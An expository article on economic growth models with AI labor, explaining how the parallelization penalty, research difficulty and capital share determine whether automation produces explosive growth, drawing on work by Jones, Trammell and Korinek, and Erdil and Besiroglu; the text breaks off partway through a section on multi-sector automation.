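# How parallelization penalties change the conditions for explosive growth

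## Research, capital and AI labor in a growth model

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over time. Economists built the standard ones to explain why people in rich countries are ten or twenty times richer than people a century or two ago. In these models, some workers use machines to produce goods, while others do research that improves the technology used in production. More recently, several economists have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these models as a kind of labor that firms can build more of. Many of the resulting models predict growth that speeds up without limit.

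The prediction of explosive growth depends on a few numbers, including the size of the parallelization penalty, which is the loss in output per researcher when more researchers work at the same time. If a thousand researchers working side by side discover much less than ten times as much as a hundred do, then a very large number of AI researchers will achieve less than proportionally more.

### Goods and capital

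The first equation gives the output of goods:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the capital stock (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, the capital share, is the percentage rise in output that comes from 1% more capital. If α is one third, doubling capital alone multiplies output by about 1.26. Doubling both capital and workers doubles output, since a second factory with the same equipment and crew makes as much as the first.

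Technology is different because a second factory can use the first one's designs at no extra cost. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours on a design, and one factory with 100 workers uses it to produce 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. Two factories with 200 workers produce 4 trillion with the same design. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and designed a better drive, the two factories would produce 6 trillion, so doubling every input would triple output.

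Capital comes from output that people save instead of consuming:

dK/dt = sY − δK

The left side is the change in the capital stock, s is the share of output saved, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. As long as α is below 1, saving cannot sustain growth by itself, because each extra machine adds less output than the last while wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines. But saving does amplify improvements in technology. If A rises by 1%, output rises by 1% and capital eventually does too. The extra capital raises output by another α%, which leads to more capital, and so on in ever smaller rounds. In total, output rises by 1/(1−α)%, or 1.5% when α is one third. In the long run, output per person therefore grows at g_A/(1−α), where g_A is the growth rate of technology.

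### The research equation

Where does the growth in A come from? The third equation answers this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

R is research input, which for the moment means the number of human researchers. (A constant that depends only on the units has dropped out.)

The stepping-on-toes exponent, λ, is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when research input rises by 1% at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it by 62% if λ = 0.7 and by 32% if λ = 0.4. Doubling the pace takes 2.7 times as many researchers if λ = 0.7 and 5.7 times as many if λ = 0.4. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives duplication as the reason to expect a λ below 1, since two teams working at the same time may find the same thing. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe λ as a measure of how imperfectly research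 can run in parallel, which also covers experiments that cannot start until others have finished.

The difficulty exponent β describes what past discoveries do to later ones. Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

Suppose technology initially grows at 2% a year and the number of researchers never changes. With β = 0, growth stays at 2% forever. With β = 0.5, it falls to 1.4% by the time technology has doubled, and with β = 1, it falls to 1%.

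Jones writes this exponent as φ, which equals 1 − β and combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but they also use up the easy finds. If β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is larger, and a researcher adds more to A each year than a predecessor did. The growth *rate* still falls, because this addition has grown by a smaller proportion than A has.

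The exponents λ and β describe different kinds of diminishing returns. λ describes the losses at any given moment from people doing research in parallel, and β describes how research gets harder over time as the easy problems are solved. A lone researcher still runs out of easy problems, despite having nobody's work to duplicate. If a thousand researchers enter a new field at once, they get in each other's way even while easy problems are plentiful.

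The long-run effect of research on technology depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. If research input rises by 1% and stays there, technology ends up r% higher than it would otherwise have been. But economies with the same r can respond at different speeds. Suppose one economy has λ = 1 and β = 3, and another has λ = 0.4 and β = 1.2. Both have an r of one third, the figure that Trammell and Korinek take from earlier measurements. In either economy, a permanent tenfold increase in researchers eventually raises technology to about 2.15 times the level it would otherwise have reached. In the first, the pace of discovery jumps tenfold at once, then falls quickly as problems get harder. In the second, it jumps 2.5-fold and falls slowly. We therefore need r to predict the long-run effect of a surge in research, and λ as well to predict its effect in the first few years.

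### Why growth came to depend on population

In Romer's 1990 model, profit-seeking firms pay for the research that advances technology. Its research equation amounts to setting λ = 1 and β = 0, with research input measured as human capital (years of education and training). With a fixed amount of human capital in research, technology grows at a constant rate forever. Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result", and defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out.

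With β = 0, however, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer held total human capital fixed, so this caused no problem within his model, but it conflicts with the data. The American research force has grown since 1870, so growth should have accelerated. Instead, as Jones points out, a constant rate of 1.8% a year fits American income per person over that period very well.

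Jones's 1995 reply to Romer, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, uses a research equation that allows both a λ below 1 and a β above 0. Setting β above 0 removes the false prediction that a growing research force keeps raising the growth rate, because the extra researchers are needed to offset the rising difficulty of research. Lowering λ to 0.4 while keeping β at 0 would only make the growth rate rise less steeply.

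The consequence is easy to derive. For the growth rate R^λ / A^β to hold steady, its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λn, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and in the long run that cannot exceed the growth rate of the population. The bottom grows at β g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) n = r n

If r is one third and the population grows at 1% a year, technology grows at a third of a percent a year. If α is also one third, output per person grows at half a percent a year. If the population stops growing, technology still improves, but ever more slowly. Moving more workers into research raises the level of technology, but growth then returns to its old long-run rate. Models from the 1960s also linked long-run growth to population growth, and Jones recounts that William Nordhaus, who derived the link in 1969, called it a "peculiar result".

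### What AI labor changes

Population determines the pace of growth in this model because people are the only input that saving cannot increase. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call an input accumulable if reinvesting output increases its stock. Machines are accumulable. If AI systems can do what workers do, labor becomes accumulable too, because firms can spend part of their output on chips to run more AI workers.

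To put this into the research equation, split research input into a part that firms can build and a part that they cannot:

R = K^f L^(1−f)

Here K is the capital assigned to research, including AI labor, and L is the number of people assigned to it. They are fixed fractions of total capital and total population. The exponent f is the automated share of research, which ranges from 0, when people do all of it, to 1, when AI and machines do. If capital grows at 3% a year and population at 1%, research input grows at 1% a year when f is 0, 2% when f is one half, and 3% when f is 1.

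Growth does not have to stop at 3%. Faster growth in research input makes technology grow faster, which raises output and therefore the capital stock, and more capital raises research input again. The loop gain, Γ = r f/(1−α), measures the strength of one round of this feedback and determines whether growth settles down or keeps accelerating.

The penalty λ now applies to AI researchers as well as human ones, and it greatly affects the size of the initial effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months. If research input grew at the same rate, it would rise by about 130% a year. At a given level of technology, the pace of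 discovery would also rise by about 130% a year with λ = 1, but by about 39% with λ = 0.4.

### Automation as a rise in the capital share

AI can also take over work in the production of goods. The usual way to represent this goes back to *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1998), which models innovations that need less labor and more capital. In the model's simplest version, making goods requires a list of tasks, some done by labor and the rest by capital, and each task has an exponent that reflects its weight in output. If there are ten tasks with an exponent of 0.1 each and machines do three of them, the exponents on capital sum to α = 0.3. When a machine takes over a fourth task, that task's 0.1 moves from L to K and α becomes 0.4.

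Output per person grows at g_A/(1−α), so automation of this kind raises long-run growth even if technology improves no faster than before. If technology grows 1% a year, output per person grows 1.4% a year when α is 0.3, 2.5% when α is 0.6 and 10% when α is 0.9.

Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that Zeira's account fits the historical record poorly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the industrial revolution, so by his account growth and the capital share should both have kept rising. But both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

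One solution is to assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In the version Trammell and Korinek present, automating some tasks lets workers concentrate on the rest, which resembles an improvement in labor more than a rise in α. This model and the one in which automation raises α agree again once machines can do every task, because capital can then produce output without workers. Treating automation as a rise in α is therefore safer for complete automation than for partial automation, where it may overstate the gain.

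The main papers use the same letters for different things. In the table, 0 and 1 mark values that a model fixes by assumption, and a dash means the paper has no single symbol for the quantity.

| Quantity | Symbol | Romer | Jones | Trammell and Korinek | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-on-toes exponent | λ | 1 | λ | λ | λ |
| Difficulty exponent | β | 0 | 1 − φ | β | φ |
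| Capital share in goods | α | 1 − α − β | α | α | β |
| Exponent on accumulable inputs in research | λf | 0 | 0 | ξ | λ |
| Long-run % gain in output per person from 1% more research | r/(1−α) | – | γ | – | – |

(Jones also puts an exponent σ on technology in the goods equation; the entry for γ takes σ to be 1.)

### Growth paths and the two meanings of "explosive"

These equations can produce several kinds of growth. With a constant population and no AI labor, output keeps rising while its growth rate falls toward zero. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so output growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years. Growth can also accelerate forever while output stays finite at every date. If machines do all the work of producing goods and technology improves at a steady pace, the growth rate grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% to 8% at equal intervals.

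Finite-time growth, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, is faster still. The growth rate rises until output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is what growth theory means by explosive growth. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 2%. Output first doubles in 25 years. The growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. The infinite series of doublings is over in 50 years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the equations must stop describing the economy before year 50.

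Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak keeps a rebound after a disaster from counting. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year would meet this test every year but never reach infinite output, so it would not be explosive in the theoretical sense. The hyperbolic economy that starts at 2% growth is explosive in the theoretical sense from the start, but it would take about 46 years to pass the 30% test.

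## The condition that separates explosion from faster steady growth

Economists with very different expectations of AI agree on how strong the feedback between technology and capital must be for growth to explode. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if the loop gain, Γ = r f/(1−α), is above 1, and growth settles to a steady rate if it is below 1.

### How technology and capital drive each other

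Hold the population constant for now, and measure labor in units that make L equal to 1. Putting R = K^f L^(1−f) into the research equation then gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) K^(λf)

and the capital equation becomes

dK/dt = s A K^α − δK

These are hard to read as they stand, because each variable affects its own growth as well as the other's. A change of variables removes the first kind of effect. It comes from a proof that Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents as the work of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI. In place of capital and technology, the proof uses

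k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

These rise and fall with K and A, but on a different scale. When α is 0.4, a tenfold rise in K means a fourfold rise in k.

To get dk/dt, multiply dK/dt by (1−α)K^(−α). The K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the output term, which leaves

dk/dt = (1−α) s A − (1−α) δ k

In the same way, multiplying dA/dt by β A^(β−1) cancels the A^(1−β) in the research equation:

da/dt = β K^(λf)

The last step is to write A as a^(1/β) and K as k^(1/(1−α)). Setting depreciation aside for a moment and dropping the constants (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"), we get

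dk/dt ∝ a^(1/β)

da/dt ∝ k^(λf/(1−α))

How fast each variable grows now depends only on the other variable. The loop gain is the product of the two exponents, λf/(β(1−α)) = rf/(1−α).

Jones later asked the model how one could have guessed this substitution, and it gave a general rule for Bernoulli equations. If a variable appears in its own law of motion raised to some power, raising the variable to one minus that power makes the term disappear. Capital appears as K^α and technology as A^(1−β), so the substitution uses K^(1−α) and A^β.

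The loop gain Γ is the size of the further improvement in technology that an initial improvement causes, relative to the initial one. Suppose technology improves by 1%. In the long run capital rises by 1/(1−α)%, as in any model where people save a fixed share of output. Research input then rises by f/(1−α)%, since only the automated share of research responds to capital. This eventually raises technology by a further r f/(1−α)%, so Γ = r f/(1−α). With r = 0.32, f = 1 and α = 0.4, an improvement of 1% leads to another of 0.53%, then one of 0.28%, and the series adds up to a finite total.

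The loop gain can exceed 1 even when α and f are both below 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* includes an example in which capital has an exponent of 0.5 in both goods production and research (α = λf = 0.5), and β is also 0.5. The loop gain is 2, although people still do much of the work in both activities.

### Why growth explodes when the loop gain is above 1

Call the two exponents p = 1/β and q = λf/(1−α), so that Γ = pq. Dividing the equation for a by the equation for k eliminates time and leaves a relation between a and k alone. It integrates to a simple result: once both have grown large, k is proportional to a^((p+1)/(q+1)). (ChatGPT's proof gets to the same relation by differentiating the equation for a a second time.) Putting this into the equation for a gives

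da/dt ∝ a^η, where η = q(p+1)/(q+1)

If η is 1, a grows exponentially. If η is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, and growth is explosive. This happens exactly when q(p+1) > q+1, which simplifies to pq > 1.

An economy with no parallelization penalty (λ = 1), β = 1, fully automated research and a capital share of 0.4 has a loop gain of 1.67 and an η of 1.25. Because β is 1, a is the level of technology, and each doubling of technology takes 16% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes about 17 and the third about 14, and the infinite series ends after 126 years. Population growth would only add to the inputs, so an economy that explodes with a constant population also explodes with a growing one.

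Trammell and Korinek offer a shorter route to the threshold. They assume that the capital stock stays proportional to output, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The research equation then becomes

g_A ∝ A^(λf/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates exactly when Γ is above 1, because that is when the exponent is positive. The paper has good reason to present this as intuition and refer to a longer proof by Trammell. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, so its growth rate can keep rising only if output keeps rising relative to capital. With 5% depreciation and a fixed saving rate, an economy whose capital grows at 50% a year has about an eighth as much capital per unit of output as one whose capital grows at 2%. The intuitive argument finds the right threshold but exaggerates the speed. In the example above, it implies that the explosion is complete in 54 years instead of 126.

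Depreciation, which we set aside earlier, subtracts (1−α)δk from dk/dt. ChatGPT's proof deals with it in a brief remark that the loss rises only in proportion to k, while the gain from better technology rises more steeply and eventually far exceeds it. The shortcut helps to fill in the argument. Depreciation matters most while growth is slow, and in that phase capital does stay roughly proportional to output, so growth accelerates if Γ is above 1. Once capital is growing at 50% a year, losing 5% of it hardly matters. Depreciation also can't stop the process before it starts, because capital can shrink only until saving covers depreciation, and technology never shrinks. Heavier depreciation therefore delays an explosion without changing the condition for one.

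The saving rate s does not appear in Γ either, because it multiplies the equation for k without affecting the exponents. A one-time drop in s, even a large one, therefore only slows the feedback. To prevent an explosion, s would have to keep falling toward zero as technology advanced. Seth Benzell, an economist who reviewed *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, objected to treating s as constant. In Benzell's models, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the retired, and investment can fall so far that output falls too. This could happen in an economy that still depends on wages for its saving. When machines can do all the work of production, however, Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about investors, s does not fall fast enough to prevent an explosion, because the return on saving keeps rising.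 Erdil and Besiroglu make the weaker but more general point that an economy without severe market failures will grow explosively if any feasible pattern of saving allows it to.

### An error in the original proof

The condition was correct from the start, but its first published proof was wrong. The 2017 working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* states the condition in the third of four examples of runaway growth. To prove it, Aghion, Jones and Jones multiply the growth rate of technology, A, by the growth rate of capital. They consider the case where technology grows faster than capital, so the square of its growth rate is larger than the product. They then replace capital with technology wherever this makes the expression smaller, which leaves a power of A alone. The final line gives the exponent as Γ − 1. If that were right, technology's growth rate would rise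 at least as fast as a positive power of A whenever Γ was above 1, which is enough for an explosion.

The exponents in the line before the inequality add up to λf + α − β − 1, not Γ − 1. In the paper's numerical example, where every parameter is one half, Γ − 1 is 1 but the correct sum is −0.5. The inequality then shows only that the growth rate stays above a quantity that shrinks as technology advances, so growth could die out rather than explode. The error also appears in the 2019 book.

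Trammell noticed the mistake when reviewing *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of economic research. Trammell also wrote a valid proof. The three economists replied in February 2023 that they agreed with all of the reviewers' points, and the copy of the chapter on Jones's website now has the comment "This last step is wrong" next to the line. Trammell also found several smaller mistakes in the chapter, none of which changed its main conclusions.

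Jones was glad the repair was not trivial but suspected that a cleaner argument existed, and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, Jones pasted the set-up into ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked for the condition, a formal proof and the intuition. The prompt already contained the definition of Γ and the claim that growth explodes above 1, so the model's task was to find the argument. Jones published the answer on January 2, 2026, calling it elegant and adding, "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" The name "loop gain", which engineers use for feedback in circuits, also comes from that answer.

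Erdil and Besiroglu had meanwhile proved a special case by a different method. Their condition for explosive growth is r + d > 1, where d (α in the notation used here) measures the returns to accumulable inputs in producing goods. They assume that research needs no human labor, so f = 1 and the loop gain is r/(1−α), which is above 1 exactly when r + α > 1. They usually call growth explosive when it exceeds 30% a year, but this condition is for output becoming infinite at a finite date.

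In their model, research uses up a share of each year's output, whereas in the equations above it employs a stock of capital, but the threshold is the same. Their first attempt at a proof kept technology and capital in fixed proportion, which gave an explosion only if r was above one half, even with α = 1. They use r = 0.32, an estimate for the American economy, so that argument could not settle whether growth would explode. They then let capital and technology grow at different rates, and found that output's growth rate rises at least in proportion to output raised to the power (r + α − 1)/(1/β + α). With r = 0.32, that exponent is positive for any α above 0.68.

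### The steady rate below the threshold

To see what happens when Γ is below 1, let the population grow again, at rate n. The growth rate of technology is g_A = R^λ/A^β, so it rises when λ times the growth of research input exceeds β times the growth of technology. Output per person grows at g_A/(1−α), and capital per person keeps pace with it as long as growth changes slowly. Research input then grows at n + f g_A/(1−α). Putting these together,

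growth rate of g_A = λn − β(1−Γ) g_A

The first term is the boost from population growth. The second is a drag that increases with g_A, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Feedback from capital weakens this drag and cancels it at Γ = 1.

When Γ is below 1, g_A stops changing once the two terms balance, at g_A = r n/(1−Γ). Dividing by 1−α gives the steady growth rate of output per person:

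r n / (1 − α − r f)

With only human researchers (f = 0), this rate reduces to r n/(1−α), as before. AI labor in research multiplies that rate by 1/(1−Γ), the sum of an infinite series of shrinking rounds of feedback. A loop gain Γ of 0.5 doubles the human-only rate, and 0.9 raises it tenfold.

The first table takes r = 0.32, population growth of 1% a year and fully automated research, and varies the capital share.

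| Capital share α | Loop gain Γ | Steady growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.0% |
| 0.65 | 0.91 | 10.7% |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | none: the knife-edge |

If people did all the research, growth in the first four rows would range only from 0.5% to 0.9%. Automating research roughly doubles growth at a capital share of 0.4 and multiplies it by almost twelve at 0.65. Close to the threshold, small changes in the capital share have large effects on growth. At 0.67, steady growth would be 32% a year, enough to pass Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% test without being explosive in the theoretical sense. This can happen only at capital shares between about 0.669 and 0.68.

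The middle of the table assumes that each task keeps its fixed weight in output when a machine takes it over. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* notes, before deriving the condition, that if tasks instead substitute poorly for one another, growth does not explode until machines can do every task. So an estimate that AI could soon do 70% of the work in the economy would not be enough to conclude that α had passed 0.68.

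Growth would also take a long time to reach the steady rates. Near the steady rate, the remaining gap closes by at most a fraction λn each year. If λ is 0.4 and the population grows at 1%, the gap closes by at most 0.4% a year, so halving it takes at least 170 years. In the meantime, growth could be well above the steady rate, for example if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers. A forecast for the next few decades would depend more on the size of that surge and on λ than on the figures in the table.

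The second table again assumes fully automated research. It fixes β at 1 and the capital share at 0.4, and varies the parallelization penalty. The third column assumes 1% population growth. The last column assumes a constant population, and t is time.

| λ | Loop gain Γ | Steady growth of output per person | Output if population is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5% | proportional to t^2.5 |
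| 0.4 | 0.67 | 2.0% | proportional to t^5 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 5.0% | proportional to t^10 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | none: the knife-edge | exponential |

Here the penalty alone makes the difference between growth slower than today's and growth without limit. An error of 0.1 in measuring λ would matter little at the top of the table, but at the bottom it would be enough to mistake 5% growth for the knife-edge case.

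The last column shows what happens without the push from population. When n is zero and Γ is below 1, only the drag remains, and growth slows forever. Output still rises without limit, but as a power of time:

Y ∝ t^(1/(β(1−α) − λf))

With λ = 0.4, output is proportional to t^5, so its growth rate is 5/t. An economy growing at 2% today would grow at 1% in 250 years and at 0.5% in 750. With human researchers only, the decline from 2% to 1% would take 83 years. AI labor makes the growth rate fall much more slowly, but cannot keep it constant unless the number of people also grows.

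At Γ = 1, the drag disappears. If the population is constant, growth settles at a constant rate, which now depends on the saving rate and the number of people. If the population grows, the growth rate keeps rising forever, though output stays finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this accelerating growth a Type I explosion, and reserve Type II for output that becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy would have a Γ of exactly 1, but one with Γ slightly above or below 1 could look much the same for a long time.

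### How heavy a penalty prevents an explosion

The threshold is easier to interpret when we solve it for λ. Growth explodes if

λ f > β(1−α)

When α = 1, all inputs to goods production are accumulable and the right-hand side is zero. Any λ above zero then leads to an explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find, as long as capital does some of the research. Trammell drew this conclusion in the review of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, adding that it "could have been the paper's headline result" but that the chapter never quite states it.

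The reason is that capital no longer runs into diminishing returns. With Y = AK, capital grows at the rate sA − δ, so its growth rate rises whenever technology improves. However heavy the penalty, research input grows fast enough to overcome it. The growth rate of technology approaches

g_A = λ f s A/(1+β)

and a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own level becomes infinite at a finite date. Here the penalty and the difficulty of research affect only the timing. Suppose saving adds 10% a year to the capital stock (sA = 0.1), research is fully automated, β is 1.2 and depreciation is negligible. Once the economy is on this path, output becomes infinite after 55 years if λ is 0.4, and after 220 years if λ is 0.1.

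The exception is an economy in which capital does all the production but none of the research (f = 0). A constant number of human researchers would still improve technology, ever more slowly, and each improvement would raise the growth rate of capital. Growth would accelerate without limit, but output would stay finite at every date.

If the capital share α is below 1, a heavy enough parallelization penalty can prevent an explosion, and β determines how heavy it has to be. With α at 0.4 and research fully automated, the critical value of λ, below which growth does not explode, is 0.3 when β is 0.5, 0.6 when β is 1, and 0.9 when β is 1.5. When β is 3, the critical value is 1.8, so growth would not explode even if research ran perfectly in parallel (λ = 1). Automating only half of research doubles these critical values. If research is fully automated and β is 1 or less, the difficulty of research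 can prevent an explosion only if λ and α are both below 1.

Knowing λ is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold an economy is on. The two economies from the earlier example, one with λ = 1 and β = 3 and the other with λ = 0.4 and β = 1.2, both have an r of one third. With fully automated research, both explode if the capital share is above two thirds, but at different speeds. With a capital share of 0.8, if the first doubling of technology on the accelerating path takes 20 years in each, the explosion is over after about 97 years in the first economy and 118 in the second.

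Even complete automation might leave α slightly below 1, because production also uses land and other natural resources, which nobody can accumulate. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at less than 5%, which would let the capital share rise to at least 0.95. With a capital share of 0.95 and r = 0.32, growth would explode once the automated share of research passed about 0.16.

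## The case that growth explodes despite the penalty

A parallelization penalty lowers the loop gain, and automation raises it. Economists who expect growth to explode argue that automation will far outweigh the penalty once AI can do most work. Their argument is strongest if AI and machines do everything, because then only an extreme penalty would keep the loop gain below 1. In a newer model, automating about an eighth of workers' tasks could be enough for explosive growth, because research on computer chips has had far higher returns than research in general. This result depends more heavily on λ than the result for full automation does.

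### When machines can do all the work

With r = 0.32 and fully automated research, growth explodes at any capital share above 0.68, a threshold Erdil and Besiroglu consider low. Capital and labor have a combined exponent close to 1 today. If AI turns labor into something firms can build, nearly all of that exponent belongs to accumulable inputs. Growth would then avoid exploding only if inputs that nobody can build accounted for almost a third of production.

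Natural resources are the obvious candidate, but their share of output is below 5%, and Trammell and Korinek see little sign of it rising. With a land share of 5%, growth explodes as long as r is above 0.05.

If β stays the same, the parallelization penalty would have to be heavy enough to shrink λ by a factor of 6.4 to bring r down from 0.32 to 0.05. If λ is 1 today, it would have to be 0.16 instead. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise the pace of discovery by only 11%, and doubling the pace would take 84 times as many researchers. If λ is 0.4 today, it would have to be about 0.06, and doubling the pace would take some 65,000 times as many researchers. The margin for error in β is equally large, so growth would still explode if ideas got harder to find six times as fast as estimated.

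The land share is a weaker point because it may not stay at 5%. The calculation assumes that resources keep the same share of output however scarce they become relative to machines. If machines substitute poorly for resources, that share rises as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to keep accelerating until the resource share is so high that the condition for an explosion no longer holds. With r = 0.32 and fully automated research, the condition stops holding at a share of 32%.

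How much growth this allows depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1 the resource share never changes, and at 0 no number of machines makes up for a missing resource. If the supply of resources is fixed and the economy uses them no more efficiently, output grows about 1,700-fold before the resource share rises from 5% to 32% at an elasticity of 0.8, but only 6.4-fold at 0.5 and by 60% at 0.2. Trammell and Korinek cite studies of energy in which the elasticity is often far below 1 over short periods but much higher over longer ones. A sudden explosion would therefore run into resource limits sooner than a gradual one.

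Erdil and Besiroglu look at physical quantities instead of shares. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Even if resource use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow roughly a hundredfold. That would take almost 18 years at 30% a year, so these limits leave room for explosive growth, which they define as growth of more than 30% a year.

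Erdil and Besiroglu worry more about delays in building factories and power plants. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require the world to grow twice as fast as that peak, which they think is feasible when AI can help with the building.

They also estimate from history how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. Applying a simple statistical rule to this record gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They put the chance that such a bottleneck prevents explosive growth lower, between 10% and 33%, because the specific candidates look weak.

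### Growth from AI workers alone

Could output grow very fast even if extra researchers discovered nothing? Erdil and Besiroglu build a second model in which technology never improves, so λ plays no part. Firms invest in AI workers and in ordinary capital, and together these produce the output that pays for more of both. With American figures for output, employment and capital in 2019, and negligible depreciation, output grows at

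g = 1262 s / c^0.7

Here s is the saving rate and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one person.

The cost, c, depends on how much computation such a system needs. If it needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, c was about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. A saving rate of 20% then gives growth of 30% a year. If it needs 10^16 operations a second, near the top of the range of estimates, c is $150,000 and growth is 6%. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut c from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

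This growth is explosive only in the 30% sense, because its rate is constant and output never becomes infinite. With a land share of 5%, the rate would decline slowly, from 30% a year to 21% by the time the stock of machines and AI workers had grown a thousandfold.

The formula leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of enormous demand on chip prices. A deeper objection is that AI workers using today's technology can only make more of today's goods. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people consume it, but here the same number of people would have to consume a thousand times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth much harder if AI cannot also speed up research, but they reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

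Even slow technological progress can support fast growth when production is automated. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with a fixed supply of land in which technology improves at a steady pace that AI cannot change. If that pace is 1% a year, raising the capital share from one third to 0.95 raises growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. So even if adding researchers did nothing for research, full automation of production could still multiply growth by about thirteen, provided technology kept improving at its old pace.

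### Historical precedent and the odds

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) finds a precedent for accelerating growth in the distant past. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, but over the last 10,000 years the growth of world output accelerated greatly. For most of that time labor was accumulable, since more food supported more people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and so produced more food. This feedback loop ended when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

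Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations for an automated economy also describe the earlier human economy, with people in place of machines. Growth in such an economy accelerates only if r is larger than land's share of output, and that share was far larger in farming societies than it is today. If the models correctly explain why growth accelerated, r for human discovery must once have been well above 0.05, despite any penalty for working in parallel. However, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that scholars disagree about how reliable the ancient data are and how well accelerating models fit them.

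Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth in the 30% sense, assuming that AI can do nearly all work. They give each of five objections a 10% to 33% chance of preventing it: regulation, inputs that cannot accumulate, slow automation, AI systems that do not reliably do what people want, and misleading statistics. They give each of the other four 1% to 10%. They put unexpectedly hard research, the objection closest to a heavy parallelization penalty, in this lower group because AI workers could raise output even if technology stagnated.

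If the nine objections were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would leave about a 24% chance of explosive growth this century. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider it about as likely as not. They argue that the objections tend to fail together, since AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They do not quantify this correlation, so their final estimate relies heavily on judgment.

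Later work at Epoch AI, the research group behind their paper, supports this view. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth surged more easily than expected in GATE, the group's model of AI automation. Their conclusion is "moderate optimism", whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

### Automating research but not production

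AI might take over research well before it can do most other work. In the version of this case that Trammell and Korinek analyze, technology makes workers more productive, but production still needs them. The capital stock then grows only in proportion to A × L. Using this capital for fully automated research, and holding the population constant, gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. This condition is stricter than the one-sector model's r > 1 − α because technology here improves only labor. Trammell and Korinek take r to be about one third, which is too low for an explosion. At that value, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate, and growth would still stop in the long run if the population stopped growing.

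The surge before that long run could matter more. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so research could absorb far more computing power before the capital stock became a constraint. Trammell and Korinek suggest that such a surge would shorten the wait for machines that can do everything else. Full automation of production would then make the temporary acceleration permanent.

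An r of one third is also an average over very different kinds of research. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months while its research workforce has grown only one fifth as fast, which implies an r of about 5 if chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. A similar comparison suggests an r above 1 for AI software. If AI automates these fields first, a single r for the whole economy misses much of the feedback.

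### Automating part of every sector

In a later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model an economy in which research in one sector can make research in the others more productive. Their application to AI has four sectors, one that produces goods and three that do research. Software research gets more work out of each unit of computing power, hardware research gets more computing power out of each dollar, and general research raises the level of technology, A, in the rest of the economy.

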